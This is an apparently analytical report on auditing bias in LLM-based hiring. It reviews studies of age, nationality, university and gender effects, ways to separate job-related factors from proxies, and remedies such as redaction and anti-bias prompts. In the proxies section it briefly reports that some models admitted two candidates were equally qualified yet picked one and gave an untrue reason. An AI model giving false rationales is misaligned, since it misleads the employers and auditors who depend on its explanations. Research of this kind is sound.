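| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |

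After post-training, the models shut out an average of 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, compared with about 1% if they had chosen at random. Older candidates were therefore 39% more likely to be shut out, although they won only about 11% fewer individual contests.

Most of the overall rise comes from post-trained models responding more to qualifications, which made them agree more, rather than from bias. A candidate with few relevant skills should lose to a better one whichever model decides. The correlation between models' choices, averaged over candidates' identities, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.09. Bias does explain the differences between groups, since every group had the same qualifications.

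The rates also don't predict how many real applicants would be excluded, because all ten models judged the same candidate against the same rival for the same vacancy. Someone who applies to ten employers faces different rivals each time and would probably beat some of them. The rates also depend heavily on the format. When the models rated one candidate at a time, between 47% and 55% of candidates in each group counted as excluded after post-training. Older candidates still fared worse, but the average shift against them was only 0.075 points on a 10-point scale.

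According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers, women and Black applicants.

### Higher scores for older applicants

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result. In June 2024 they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and then score them from 1 to 100. In these résumés, candidates with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. US census data show no such age difference between working men and women.

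ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. Older men scored highest, but among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The effect of age was small. With occupation and name held constant, an applicant 20 years older scored about 0.8 points higher out of 100.

Because ChatGPT wrote the résumés itself, the older applicants differed from the younger ones in career as well as age, so this was not a matched test. The higher scores may reflect longer experience, the factor that mattered most in the test by Hoffmann and colleagues.

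Both results could come from the same scorer. Suppose it adds 0.10 points for each year of experience and subtracts 0.04 for each year of age. A 50-year-old with 25 years' experience scores 1.2 points above a 30-year-old with five years. If both résumés list five years, the 50-year-old scores 0.8 points lower. Real older applicants would do well on average, but the scorer would still penalise age, and older people who change careers would suffer most.

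### Opinions about older workers

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models directly about age, in 12 languages. The models rated two opposite statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). One was that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and the other swapped the two groups.

Guey and colleagues write in their abstract that all ten models favoured older workers. Their detailed results show a significant lean in nine, and even that lean rarely means agreement. They calculated the lean by reversing the sign of the answers to the second statement and averaging them with the answers to the first. The table shows the answers to the second statement with their original sign.

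| Model | Younger workers benefit organisations more | Older workers benefit organisations more | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | 0.77 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07, not significant |

Most models disagreed with both the statement favouring older workers and the one favouring younger workers, but they disagreed more strongly with the latter. Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed, on average, that older workers are the better choice. Guey and colleagues describe Llama as the model that rejected both claims, but that description does not account for the reversed sign.

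Blackham (2026) reports in *Over 45 and looking for a job?* that she told ChatGPT she was a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas", and asked what age group to hire. It recommended people aged 21 to 30 and also 30 to 45. Some months later, it recommended people in their 30s to 50s. Two conversations are little evidence, and her request used words that many people associate with youth. But the conversations show that a model can recommend an age range to an employer who asks for one.

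A model's opinions about age can differ from its choices between candidates because the tasks are different. Post-training may have taught the model to reject obvious generalisations, such as a statement that one age group is better. A choice between two profiles presents only two graduation years among other details, and a small effect of the year can decide a close contest. GLM 4 had the largest penalty for older candidates in *Monocultural Biases*, about 13 points, while the related GLM-4.7 Flash leaned slightly towards older workers in *BiasLab*. However, these are different versions, so the contrast may come from the model and not the task. Giving both tasks to one model would settle this. Until then, employers should give much more weight to tests of choices, because those are closer to what a hiring system does.

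### Choosing between immigrants

Opinions and choices also diverged in a test of national origin. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between two applicants 10,000 times. The applicants varied at random in nine respects, including country of origin, education and job plans. The design came from an earlier survey of Americans, so the models' choices can be compared with people's.

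Mao and Zhao also asked the models about their preferences. Both rated Germany and France favourably for their economies and education, and rated Poland lower. The models suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks.

The choices followed a different pattern. Mao and Zhao publish a coefficient for each country compared with India. The formula that turned the Austrian employment model's totals into chances also converts this coefficient into the chance that an applicant from that country is chosen over an otherwise identical one from India:

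| Country of origin | Survey respondents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| France | 52% | 57% | 48% |
| Poland | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Mexico | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Sudan | 42% | 48% | 58% |
| Somalia | 43% | 46% | 53% |
| Iraq | 35% | 48% | 59% |

The survey respondents penalised applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. GPT-3.5 did not significantly penalise applicants from these countries, and GPT-4 significantly favoured Iraqis and Sudanese over Indians. GPT-4 also chose Polish applicants about as often as German ones and showed no preference for the French, contrary to its own ranking.

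In Mao and Zhao's tests, three of nine countries differed significantly from India with GPT-3.5, and five did with GPT-4. They conclude that nationality was not a major factor because most countries did not differ significantly from India, but this is true only of GPT-3.5. Nationality did matter much less than job plans. About 99% of the time, GPT-4 would choose an applicant with a US job contract over an otherwise identical one who planned to look for work after arriving.

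The interviews were just as poor a guide to how gender affected the choices. GPT-3.5 answered that gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet its coefficients imply that it would choose a man over an identical woman only 42% of the time. An auditor who relied on a model's explanations would have missed this bias against men and looked for one against Iraqis, which the choices don't show.

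### Need or merit

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested more countries, although not in hiring. Five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. One researcher was from one of 80 countries in the "Global South", a group of mostly poorer countries, and the other was from one of 32 in the "Global North".

| Model | Chose the researcher from the Global South |
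|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% |

The three large models mainly favoured poorer countries. They chose researchers from Ethiopia and Rwanda almost every time but seldom chose those from Qatar or Saudi Arabia, which are on the same list. When two countries had equal incomes, the preference was weak or absent. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of income. Claude declined to choose in 3% of cases, usually on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination.

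The large models' preference may disappear in hiring, because an employer does not normally hire the neediest candidate, while a professor who shares an article may reasonably consider who needs it most. The format may matter as well, since every model approved every request in the study's pilot, which presented one request at a time. In 39% of Claude's explanations involving Georgia, it mentioned that the name could mean the US state, so an auditor should avoid ambiguous country names or add a capital city.

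### The country of the university

A foreign degree is one of the most common signs of nationality on a résumé. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) comes closest to testing its effect. Four models scored candidates from 0 to 10 in 30 scenarios, some of which involved hiring a research scientist. The university changed while the credentials stayed the same.

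| | United States | Latin America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM, Mexico: 7.53 | 0.23 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 | 0.02 |

A US university added 0.13 points on average across the rows, and a prestigious one added 0.18 on average across the columns. In the hiring scenarios alone, country had a slightly larger effect than prestige (0.19 against 0.16), but the margins of error overlap.

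Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache treat the first figure as the effect of country, but nearly all of it comes from comparing MIT with UNAM, which ranks well below MIT. The two less prestigious universities scored almost the same. Much of the apparent effect of country could therefore be a further effect of prestige, and four universities are too few to tell. The study also did not test nationality directly, because a Mexican can study at MIT and an American at UNAM.

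In a related experiment with the same four models, changing the name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan had no significant effect, but changing the university from MIT to Guayaquil lowered the score by 0.30. An employer that tested only names would have missed that its system marked down graduates of a foreign university.

### Interviews from India and the UK

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded interviews with about 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK, removed names and places from the transcripts, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score them from 1 to 5. Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower on hireability, general impression and storytelling. On self-promotion, only GPT-4o showed a significant gap.

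Part of the gap could come from style, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary. After Rao and colleagues adjusted for five such features, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. They take this as a sign that the models favour Western ways of speaking.

The two groups differed in too many other ways to support that conclusion. The Indian participants were all university students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The adjustment did not account for age, experience or the length of the answers. The software that transcribed the recordings can be less accurate with non-Western accents, although the researchers checked manually and found that most errors involved names, which they had removed. Without scores from human interviewers, nobody can tell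 whether the UK participants gave better answers.

A second experiment, by Rao and colleagues, was properly matched. They put names that signalled gender, caste and region into 50 of the Indian transcripts and found no robust differences in GPT-4o's scores. Every name was Indian, so the experiment could not detect a preference for British candidates over Indian ones. To test for that, researchers could write the same answers in Indian and British English and submit each version under both an Indian and a British name.

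### Citizenship and permission to work

No published hiring test appears to change only a candidate's stated citizenship, or only their permission to work, and none appears to give candidates of different nationalities the same foreign degree. Until someone publishes such tests, an employer that recruits internationally will have to run them on its own system.

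## Telling job-related factors from proxies

When a score favours candidates with a feature that one group has more often, the auditor still has to decide whether the feature belongs in the score. The same feature can carry information about both the work and the candidate's group, so fixed lists of job-related factors and proxies would not settle the question. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of postcode, which predicts ethnicity well in a segregated city but may also hold information relevant to the decision. The answer also depends on the job, since Mandarin matters for a receptionist whose callers speak it but not for a bookkeeper whose clients don't.

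Asking an LLM for its reasons doesn't help much. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and the option of choosing neither. Some models acknowledged that the qualifications were equal but still picked a candidate and gave an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" when both résumés were formatted similarly.

### Five features that can be both

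The languages a candidate speaks predict whether they can serve people who speak those languages. They are also among the clearest signs of ethnicity and national origin on a résumé without a name. Most jobs require only a certain level of the working language. A warehouse employer that deducts points for small grammatical errors in an application is probably measuring where the candidate grew up.

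Years of experience are a proxy for age and, because of career breaks, for gender. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers and found a correlation of only 0.06 between earlier experience and job performance. If both follow a bell curve, the more experienced of two workers performs better about 52% of the time. Experience in a relevant task, job or occupation was hardly a better predictor, at 0.07, and the correlation with staff turnover was zero. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job. These figures cover only people whom employers had hired, so they are weak evidence about hiring someone with no experience for a job that needs it. They still suggest that a scorer should not keep adding points for each further year. Yet too little experience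 hurt candidates most in the test of Gemini by Hoffmann and colleagues.

Career gaps are a proxy for being a woman or a carer, and the evidence on what they predict is mixed. *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2025) followed unemployed German workers and found no decline in a wide range of cognitive and other skills, although their chances of finding a job and their pay on return both fell the longer they were out of work. It found the same pattern in American data. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis) did find a loss among Greek teachers. Each further year a teacher spent without formal employment lowered their pupils' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 48th percentile. Both results can be right, since general abilities may last while the practised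 routines of a particular job fade. Neither result supports a penalty for career gaps large enough to outweigh a qualification.

The university a candidate attended may predict ability if admission was selective, or knowledge if its courses are better. It can also indicate nationality, class and, for women's colleges and historically Black colleges in the US, gender and race. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, changed the names and colleges on résumés and had 12 LLMs score them from 1 to 10. The college affected scores in more occupations than the candidate's apparent gender or race did. With Llama 3.1, it affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% with Llama 3. But the average effects they report for Llama 3.1 are tiny. Graduates of historically Black colleges scored at most 0.03 points above Ivy League graduates, and graduates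 of women's colleges at most 0.03 below. The study had no data on job performance, so it can't show which of these differences, if any, an employer could justify.

A candidate's address may predict whether they can get to work on time, but it also indicates ethnicity and class where groups live in separate areas. The employer can usually avoid this problem by asking directly about what it needs to know, such as whether the candidate can be on site by eight.

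### Does the feature reveal the group?

The auditor first tries to predict the protected attribute from the feature alone, either with a simple statistical model or by asking an LLM to guess. If the predictions are no better than chance, the feature can't be a proxy on its own. It may still be one in combination with other features, so the auditor repeats the test with everything the scorer receives.

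*Small Changes, Big Impact*, the study from Singapore, shows why the combination matters. The researchers wrote 100 résumés without names for real job ads, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. With the originals, this made 4,100 résumés. The table shows how well one model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the candidate's group, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

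| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the résumés used in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, one line about languages was enough to identify ethnicity. Gender had to be inferred from several activities and hobbies, none of which was conclusive alone. Such inferences would be harder with real résumés, because the paper deliberately used stereotypes that people would recognise, such as building PCs for men and baking for women.

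The researchers then had 18 models compare each version with the same résumé without the added details. Versions for Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups. In occupations without a clear gender majority, the Chinese versions won 65% of comparisons, the Caucasian ones 61%, the Malay ones 59% and the Indian ones 58%. All four figures are above 50%, so the models tended to favor résumés with any added details, but more for some ethnic groups than others. When the models scored résumés one at a time, men ranked above women in every ethnic group. Asking the models for a short rationale before the verdict did not reliably narrow the gaps.

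This is bias only if the added details were irrelevant to the jobs, as the study assumes. The researchers concede that a robotics club might suggest a useful skill, but point out that the ethnic ranking was the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. The same ranking could still come from skills that are useful in every occupation. Three of the five profiles for Chinese women and three of the ten Caucasian profiles name a leadership post, such as patrol leader or club president, but only one of the twenty Malay and Indian profiles does. The Caucasian profiles also list three languages each, while most of the others list two.

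A follow-up test with four models is more convincing because it added only the line about languages. The Chinese versions again did best with all four, and the gap between the highest and lowest group ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. None of the ads required Mandarin, but an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, could value the language without mentioning it. The study shows that models respond to details that reveal ethnicity, but determining how much of that response an employer could justify takes evidence about the work.

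### Does it predict the work, and equally well in each group?

To test whether a feature is job-related, the auditor needs an outcome, such as a performance rating, for people the employer has already hired. A correlation between the feature and the outcome is not enough, because it can arise from group membership alone. Suppose a company's managers underrate Black employees by 0.4 points and the city is segregated. Where employees live would then correlate with their ratings even if it had no effect on their work.

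| | Live in the north | Live in the south |
|---|---|---|
| White employees' average rating | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Black employees' average rating | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Share of employees who are white | 90% | 40% |
| Everyone's average rating | 3.56 | 3.36 |

Postcode predicts ratings across the company, so a model trained on this data would learn to prefer candidates from the north, even without ethnicity data. But postcode does not predict ratings among people of the same ethnic group. A feature that stops predicting ratings once the auditor compares people within the same group is acting as a proxy, and the employer can drop it without losing information about the work.

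A feature can also predict well in one group and badly in another. Suppose men with a career gap average 3.2 in job performance and men without one average 3.6, because many of the men with gaps had lost a job through poor work. Women average 3.6 with or without a gap, because most of their gaps followed the birth of a child. A single penalty for gaps, fitted to everyone, would underrate women with gaps. Applying the penalty only to men would be direct discrimination. The employer would do better to replace the feature with a more direct measure of ability, such as a short test of current skills.

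Biased ratings can still distort this test, and small companies seldom have enough hires in each group to run it.

### Does the gap shrink without it?

Next, the auditor removes the feature, rescores the candidates and measures the gap between groups. If the gap shrinks a lot, the feature was producing much of it. The feature may still be legitimate, since removing a genuine job requirement can have the same effect.

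If a gap remains after a feature is removed, that feature may still have contributed to it, because a model retrained without the feature will rely on correlated ones instead. Suppose a model gives one point for a local degree, which 90% of group A and 50% of group B have. This creates a gap of 0.4 points. Without the degree, the retrained model gives 0.6 points for having attended a local secondary school, which 85% of group A and 45% of group B did. The gap falls only to 0.24 points, although the degree caused all of it before. The auditor therefore has to remove related features together as well as one at a time.

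An auditor testing an LLM can delete a line from the application, but deleting almost anything may lower the score, as the Singapore comparisons suggest. Replacing the line with an equally informative one that has no link to a group is a cleaner test.

### Is there an equally good score with a smaller gap?

A feature that predicts job performance but widens the gap between groups is unnecessary if another scoring method works as well without it. US law calls such a method a less discriminatory alternative, and a claimant who presents one can win even after the employer has shown a business need for its own method.

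Employers often assume that a smaller gap must cost accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when that is true. They measure a scorer's usefulness, in the simplest case, as the share of capable candidates it passes minus the share of other candidates it passes. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ people in the two groups, of whom shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ would do well (*p*₁ being the larger), and with *n*₊ capable and *n*₋ other candidates overall, equal selection rates cost nothing as long as usefulness is no higher than

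1 − min(*n*₁ / *n*₊, *n*₂ / *n*₋) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The invented employer near the start of this report had two groups of 100 candidates, with 50 who would do well in one and 20 in the other. That makes 70 capable candidates and 130 others, so the limit is 1 − (100/130) × 0.30 = 0.77. The scorer with equal error rates passed 80% of capable candidates and 20% of the others, which gives it a usefulness of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Because this is below the limit, the employer could in principle equalise selection rates without losing anything.

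The selection that reaches 0.77 is possible only in principle. It passes all 70 capable candidates and 30 others from group B, so only someone who already knew who was capable could make it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not reach every point their formula allows. But the formula does show that a trade-off is mathematically inevitable only for scorers far more accurate than most that exist.

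*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that many models are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, so unless a company happened to pick the one with the smallest gap between groups, a better one almost certainly exists. Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search in which they retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples of the same data, kept the version with the smallest gap, and then measured it on new data. When the task was to predict whether people earn over $50,000, the gap in selection rates fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, with a small loss in usefulness, and by 1.0 point for another, with a small gain. On German credit data, the biggest fall was 1.4 points, and one search made the gap slightly wider. A search like this takes little effort, so it is worth running even though it may find little improvement.

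The fresh data is essential because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, a rule that memorises people can be perfectly accurate on one set of records, show no gap on another, and still be useless for the next applicant.

The best example from hiring involves a larger change than retraining. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company to build two models. One selected the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects it was unsure about, so that it would learn from the result.

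| | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model that picks the likeliest hires | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model that also explores | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model's selections included more than twice the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that the recruiters' did, and its hiring rate was much higher. The model still raised these applicants' share when the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender from it. It is not strictly a less discriminatory alternative to the other model, because its hiring rate was five points lower and someone would have to decide whether that is close enough. The hiring rates are partly estimates, and they don't measure how well people do the job. Li and colleagues found that higher scores went with better performance ratings and promotions, but only for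 a small group of workers.

### Two opposite mistakes in a regression

Auditors often use a regression to test whether a gap remains among comparable candidates. The result depends on which factors they hold constant. If they leave out a legitimate factor, discrimination can appear where there is none, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Included-variable bias occurs when they control for a factor that should not affect the decision, which can hide discrimination.

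Two hypothetical firms hire accountants. A professional licence is relevant to the job, but whether a candidate's degree is local or foreign is not. In group A, 70% of candidates hold the licence and 90% have a local degree. In group B, both figures are 50%. Within each group, licence holders are no more likely than others to have a local degree. Firm X gives 2 points for the licence, and Firm Y gives 1 point for a local degree.

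| What the auditor holds constant | Gap at Firm X | Gap at Firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Licence | 0 | 0.4 |
| Licence and local degree | 0 | 0 |

An auditor will find bias at both firms by controlling for no factors, and at neither by controlling for all of them. Only the middle row distinguishes the firms, and to choose it the auditor must first decide which factor is relevant to the job. A vendor that presents a long list of controls as a sign of rigour may be wrongly clearing a firm like Firm Y.

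*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in the US, had the same structure as the case of Firm Y. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance. Jung and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who points out that a regression controlling for the diploma would have shown a smaller racial gap because it controlled for the rule in dispute.

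Jung and colleagues propose a way to avoid the choice. The auditor uses every available feature to predict the outcome that matters, then compares decisions between people with the same prediction, so a feature affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. The licence would explain the gap at Firm X, but the gap at Firm Y would remain because the local degree would predict nothing. Finally, the auditor calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

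In a study of 2.2 million police stops in New York, officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped and 57% of the Black ones. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians together as for white pedestrians. Controlling for all the recorded information reduced that ratio to about 1.2. But a model estimated that 2.7% of the white pedestrians were carrying a weapon, against 1.5% of the Black ones, and comparing pedestrians with the same estimated risk of carrying one produced a ratio substantially larger than 1.2.

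A frisk has a clear purpose and officers record its outcome, but an employer usually has only managers' ratings. If those ratings are biased, the method will count the bias as merit.

### Splitting a gap into paths

Yu and colleagues divide the effect of gender or race on a score into parts. For gender, one part is direct, another runs through education and experience, which they treat as job-related, and a third runs through name and address, which they treat as proxies.

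Let *S*(*g*, *Q*, *P*) be the average score of candidates of gender *g* who have the qualifications *Q* and the names and addresses *P* typical of men (*m*) or women (*w*). Then

direct effect = *S*(*m*, *w*, *w*) − *S*(*w*, *w*, *w*)

effect through qualifications = ½ [*S*(*m*, *m*, *m*) − *S*(*m*, *w*, *m*) + *S*(*m*, *m*, *w*) − *S*(*m*, *w*, *w*)]

effect through name and address = ½ [*S*(*m*, *m*, *m*) − *S*(*m*, *m*, *w*) + *S*(*m*, *w*, *m*) − *S*(*m*, *w*, *w*)]

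The last two are averages because the result can depend on whether the qualifications or the names change first. The three parts add up to the total gap between men and women. Here is an invented case:

| Gender | Qualifications typical of | Names and addresses typical of | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | Women | 70.0 |
| Men | Women | Women | 69.0 |
| Men | Men | Women | 70.8 |
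| Men | Women | Men | 68.4 |
| Men | Men | Men | 70.0 |

The direct effect is 69.0 − 70.0 = −1.0. The effect through qualifications is the average of 1.6 and 1.8, or +1.7, and the effect through name and address is the average of −0.8 and −0.6, or −0.7. The total is zero, so men and women get the same average score, but only because the 1.7 points men gain through qualifications offset the 1.7 they lose through the other two effects.

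Real data seldom contains the middle rows because few men have women's names, so Yu and colleagues estimate them statistically. They used US population statistics to generate 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, with education and experience differing between groups roughly as they do in reality. Four LLMs scored the résumés as text, and four models that can read images scored them as pictures, with and without a photo. This made 120 cases, covering five occupations, three formats, two attributes and four models per format.

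In 6 of the 120, a direct effect and an opposite indirect one cancelled out. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, men gained 1.63 points out of 100 through qualifications but lost 0.88 directly and 0.78 through name and address. The total was −0.03, so an audit of average scores would have found nothing.

Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without a photo, and conclude that models infer gender or race and use it. This is hard to reconcile with their design, because apart from random filler, those résumés contain only information derived from age, education, experience, name and state. A model could infer gender from the name, but that is part of the effect through name and address. Once the analysis accounts for all these features, no direct effect should remain.

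The most likely explanation is that the analysis grouped names too coarsely, for instance by sorting first names into male, female and neutral, so part of their effect was counted as "direct". The two estimates often have opposite signs and similar sizes, as they would if the method had split one effect badly. For accountants scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they were +5.3 and −6.2. The effect through qualifications was statistically significant in only two of the six cancelling cases. One of these is the GPT-4o-mini case, which the objection doesn't undermine because its direct and name effects have the same sign and together offset the effect through qualifications.

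A direct effect makes sense when the résumé includes a photo, since the model receives an image of the candidate. One model's direct preference for men as construction labourers rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points with a photo.

The method also assumes that every common cause of the group, the features and the score is on record, which is true of synthetic résumés but rarely of real ones. The synthetic résumés have limits too. First names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race, so the résumés can't reproduce the racial contrast between Emily and Lakisha. The address is only a US state, which indicates ethnicity much less reliably than a neighbourhood would. All candidates are between 18 and 44. Yu and colleagues say they have not yet checked the method by planting a known bias and trying to recover it.

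They also concede that no calculation can decide which path is fair. Classifying education and experience as qualifications is a value judgment, and other classifications are possible. If an auditor classified the path through experience as unfair, part of the 1.63 points now treated as a fair explanation for the gap between male and female developers would count as unfair too.

### When access to qualifications was unequal

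People disagree about that choice because groups often had unequal chances to get an education or a first job. Some would count the qualifications anyway, arguing that the work requires them. Patients need a trained nurse, whatever kept other people out of nursing school. The employer didn't run the schools and can't repair them through hiring, and if it ignores real differences in preparation, some of the people it hires will fail, which harms them as well as customers. On this view, the remedy is better schooling and paid training, and a score that hides the difference makes it easier for governments to neglect both.

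The opposing argument is that unfairness carries over from one decision-maker to the next when each considers only its own conduct. Suppose equally able people apply for their first job, and employers hire 50% of group A and 40% of group B. A second employer that requires experience but otherwise treats everyone alike inherits an impact ratio of 0.80. It can truthfully say it did nothing wrong, and so can the next employer. The same credential may also understate ability in the group with fewer chances, because its members had to do more to earn it.

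That last claim can be tested. If people from the disadvantaged group outperform others with the same credential, the scorer is underrating them by the employer's own standard, and correcting it requires no view about justice. Evidence can also narrow the dispute when a feature hardly predicts performance, as with additional years of experience. The employer then has little to lose by giving it less weight, and nobody has to settle who was to blame for unequal access to it. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court rejected a diploma requirement because the employer had not shown that it was related to job performance.

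The disagreement remains for qualifications that matter for the job but that some groups had less chance to obtain, such as a nursing licence. An employer can't waive the licence, but it can sometimes pay for the training and select trainees by aptitude. Whether the employer or the state should pay depends on what employers owe people whom others have treated unfairly, which can't be determined from performance data.

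## Correcting a biased score and checking the correction

An employer that finds a gap it can't justify has to change its scoring system. The remedies below are listed roughly from least to most demanding. Several can make a system look fair in one test while the bias remains or a new one appears.

### Deleting or reweighting a rule

In a rule-based score, the employer can delete a rule or lower its weight and then recalculate every total. If the rule helped predict job performance, the new score will predict it less well. The employer can measure the loss by comparing how closely the old and new totals match the performance ratings of people it has hired.

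Deleting one rule leaves part of the gap in place and can also shift the disadvantage to other people. If the employer with the accounting rulebook described earlier drops the penalty for career gaps, more women pass, and the employer may raise the cut-off from 18 to 20 to limit the number of interviews. Candidates with a local degree and four years' experience, who score 18, would then fail, so the correction for women would put younger candidates at a disadvantage. To notice this, the employer has to compare selection rates at the new cut-off for every group, not just for women and men.

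### Removing identity cues

Software can delete names and pronouns before the model receives an application. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced every Japanese name with a placeholder, the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. The result shows that the filter caught the names, but it doesn't show that the filter would work on real applications, where hobbies, languages and colleges still reveal a candidate's group. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to score 42% of the redacted applications. An employer should count refusals and use a separate model to predict each candidate's group from the redacted text.

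The deletion has to happen before the scoring model receives anything. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer when the text didn't mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance was 3.85 on a logarithmic scale of odds. It rose to 7.25 when they included both the full text and a redacted copy in the conversation and told the model to consider only the copy. They succeeded by sending the redacted text to a fresh session and giving that session's answer to the first model, which usually adopted it. An employer could skip the last step and use the fresh session's answer.

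Removing cues also makes auditing harder. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their age and gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take them into account. When Kaya and Bogers measured bias for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they had to infer many users' gender from their first names. Collecting group data on a separate form avoids this problem.

### Instructing the model to be fair

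Adding a sentence against discrimination to the prompt takes almost no effort. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that such an instruction can easily work in a simple test and fail in a more realistic one.

Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and had models decide whom to interview. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. They then added details from real companies' careers pages, or told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

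| Prompt, including an anti-bias instruction | Models | Race gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open models | About 2 or less |
| With details about Meta | Mistral Small 24B | 11 |
| With details about Meta | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 |
| With details about Meta, brief reasoning before the answer | Commercial models | None measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% | Commercial models | The gap returned |

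Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page left the gaps about as large.

College affiliation alone could also produce a gap. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white.

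The main results all come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction. The gap remained despite these instructions, but the results don't show whether the instructions narrowed it, had no effect or helped to cause it. The study also covers only one occupation, without a detailed job description in the prompts, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the résumés with seven models, mostly of the same generation, and again found gaps in favour of women and Black candidates, of about 3 to 5 points. Some newer models have shown no significant gap in plain tests, but the 2025 models also passed plain tests.

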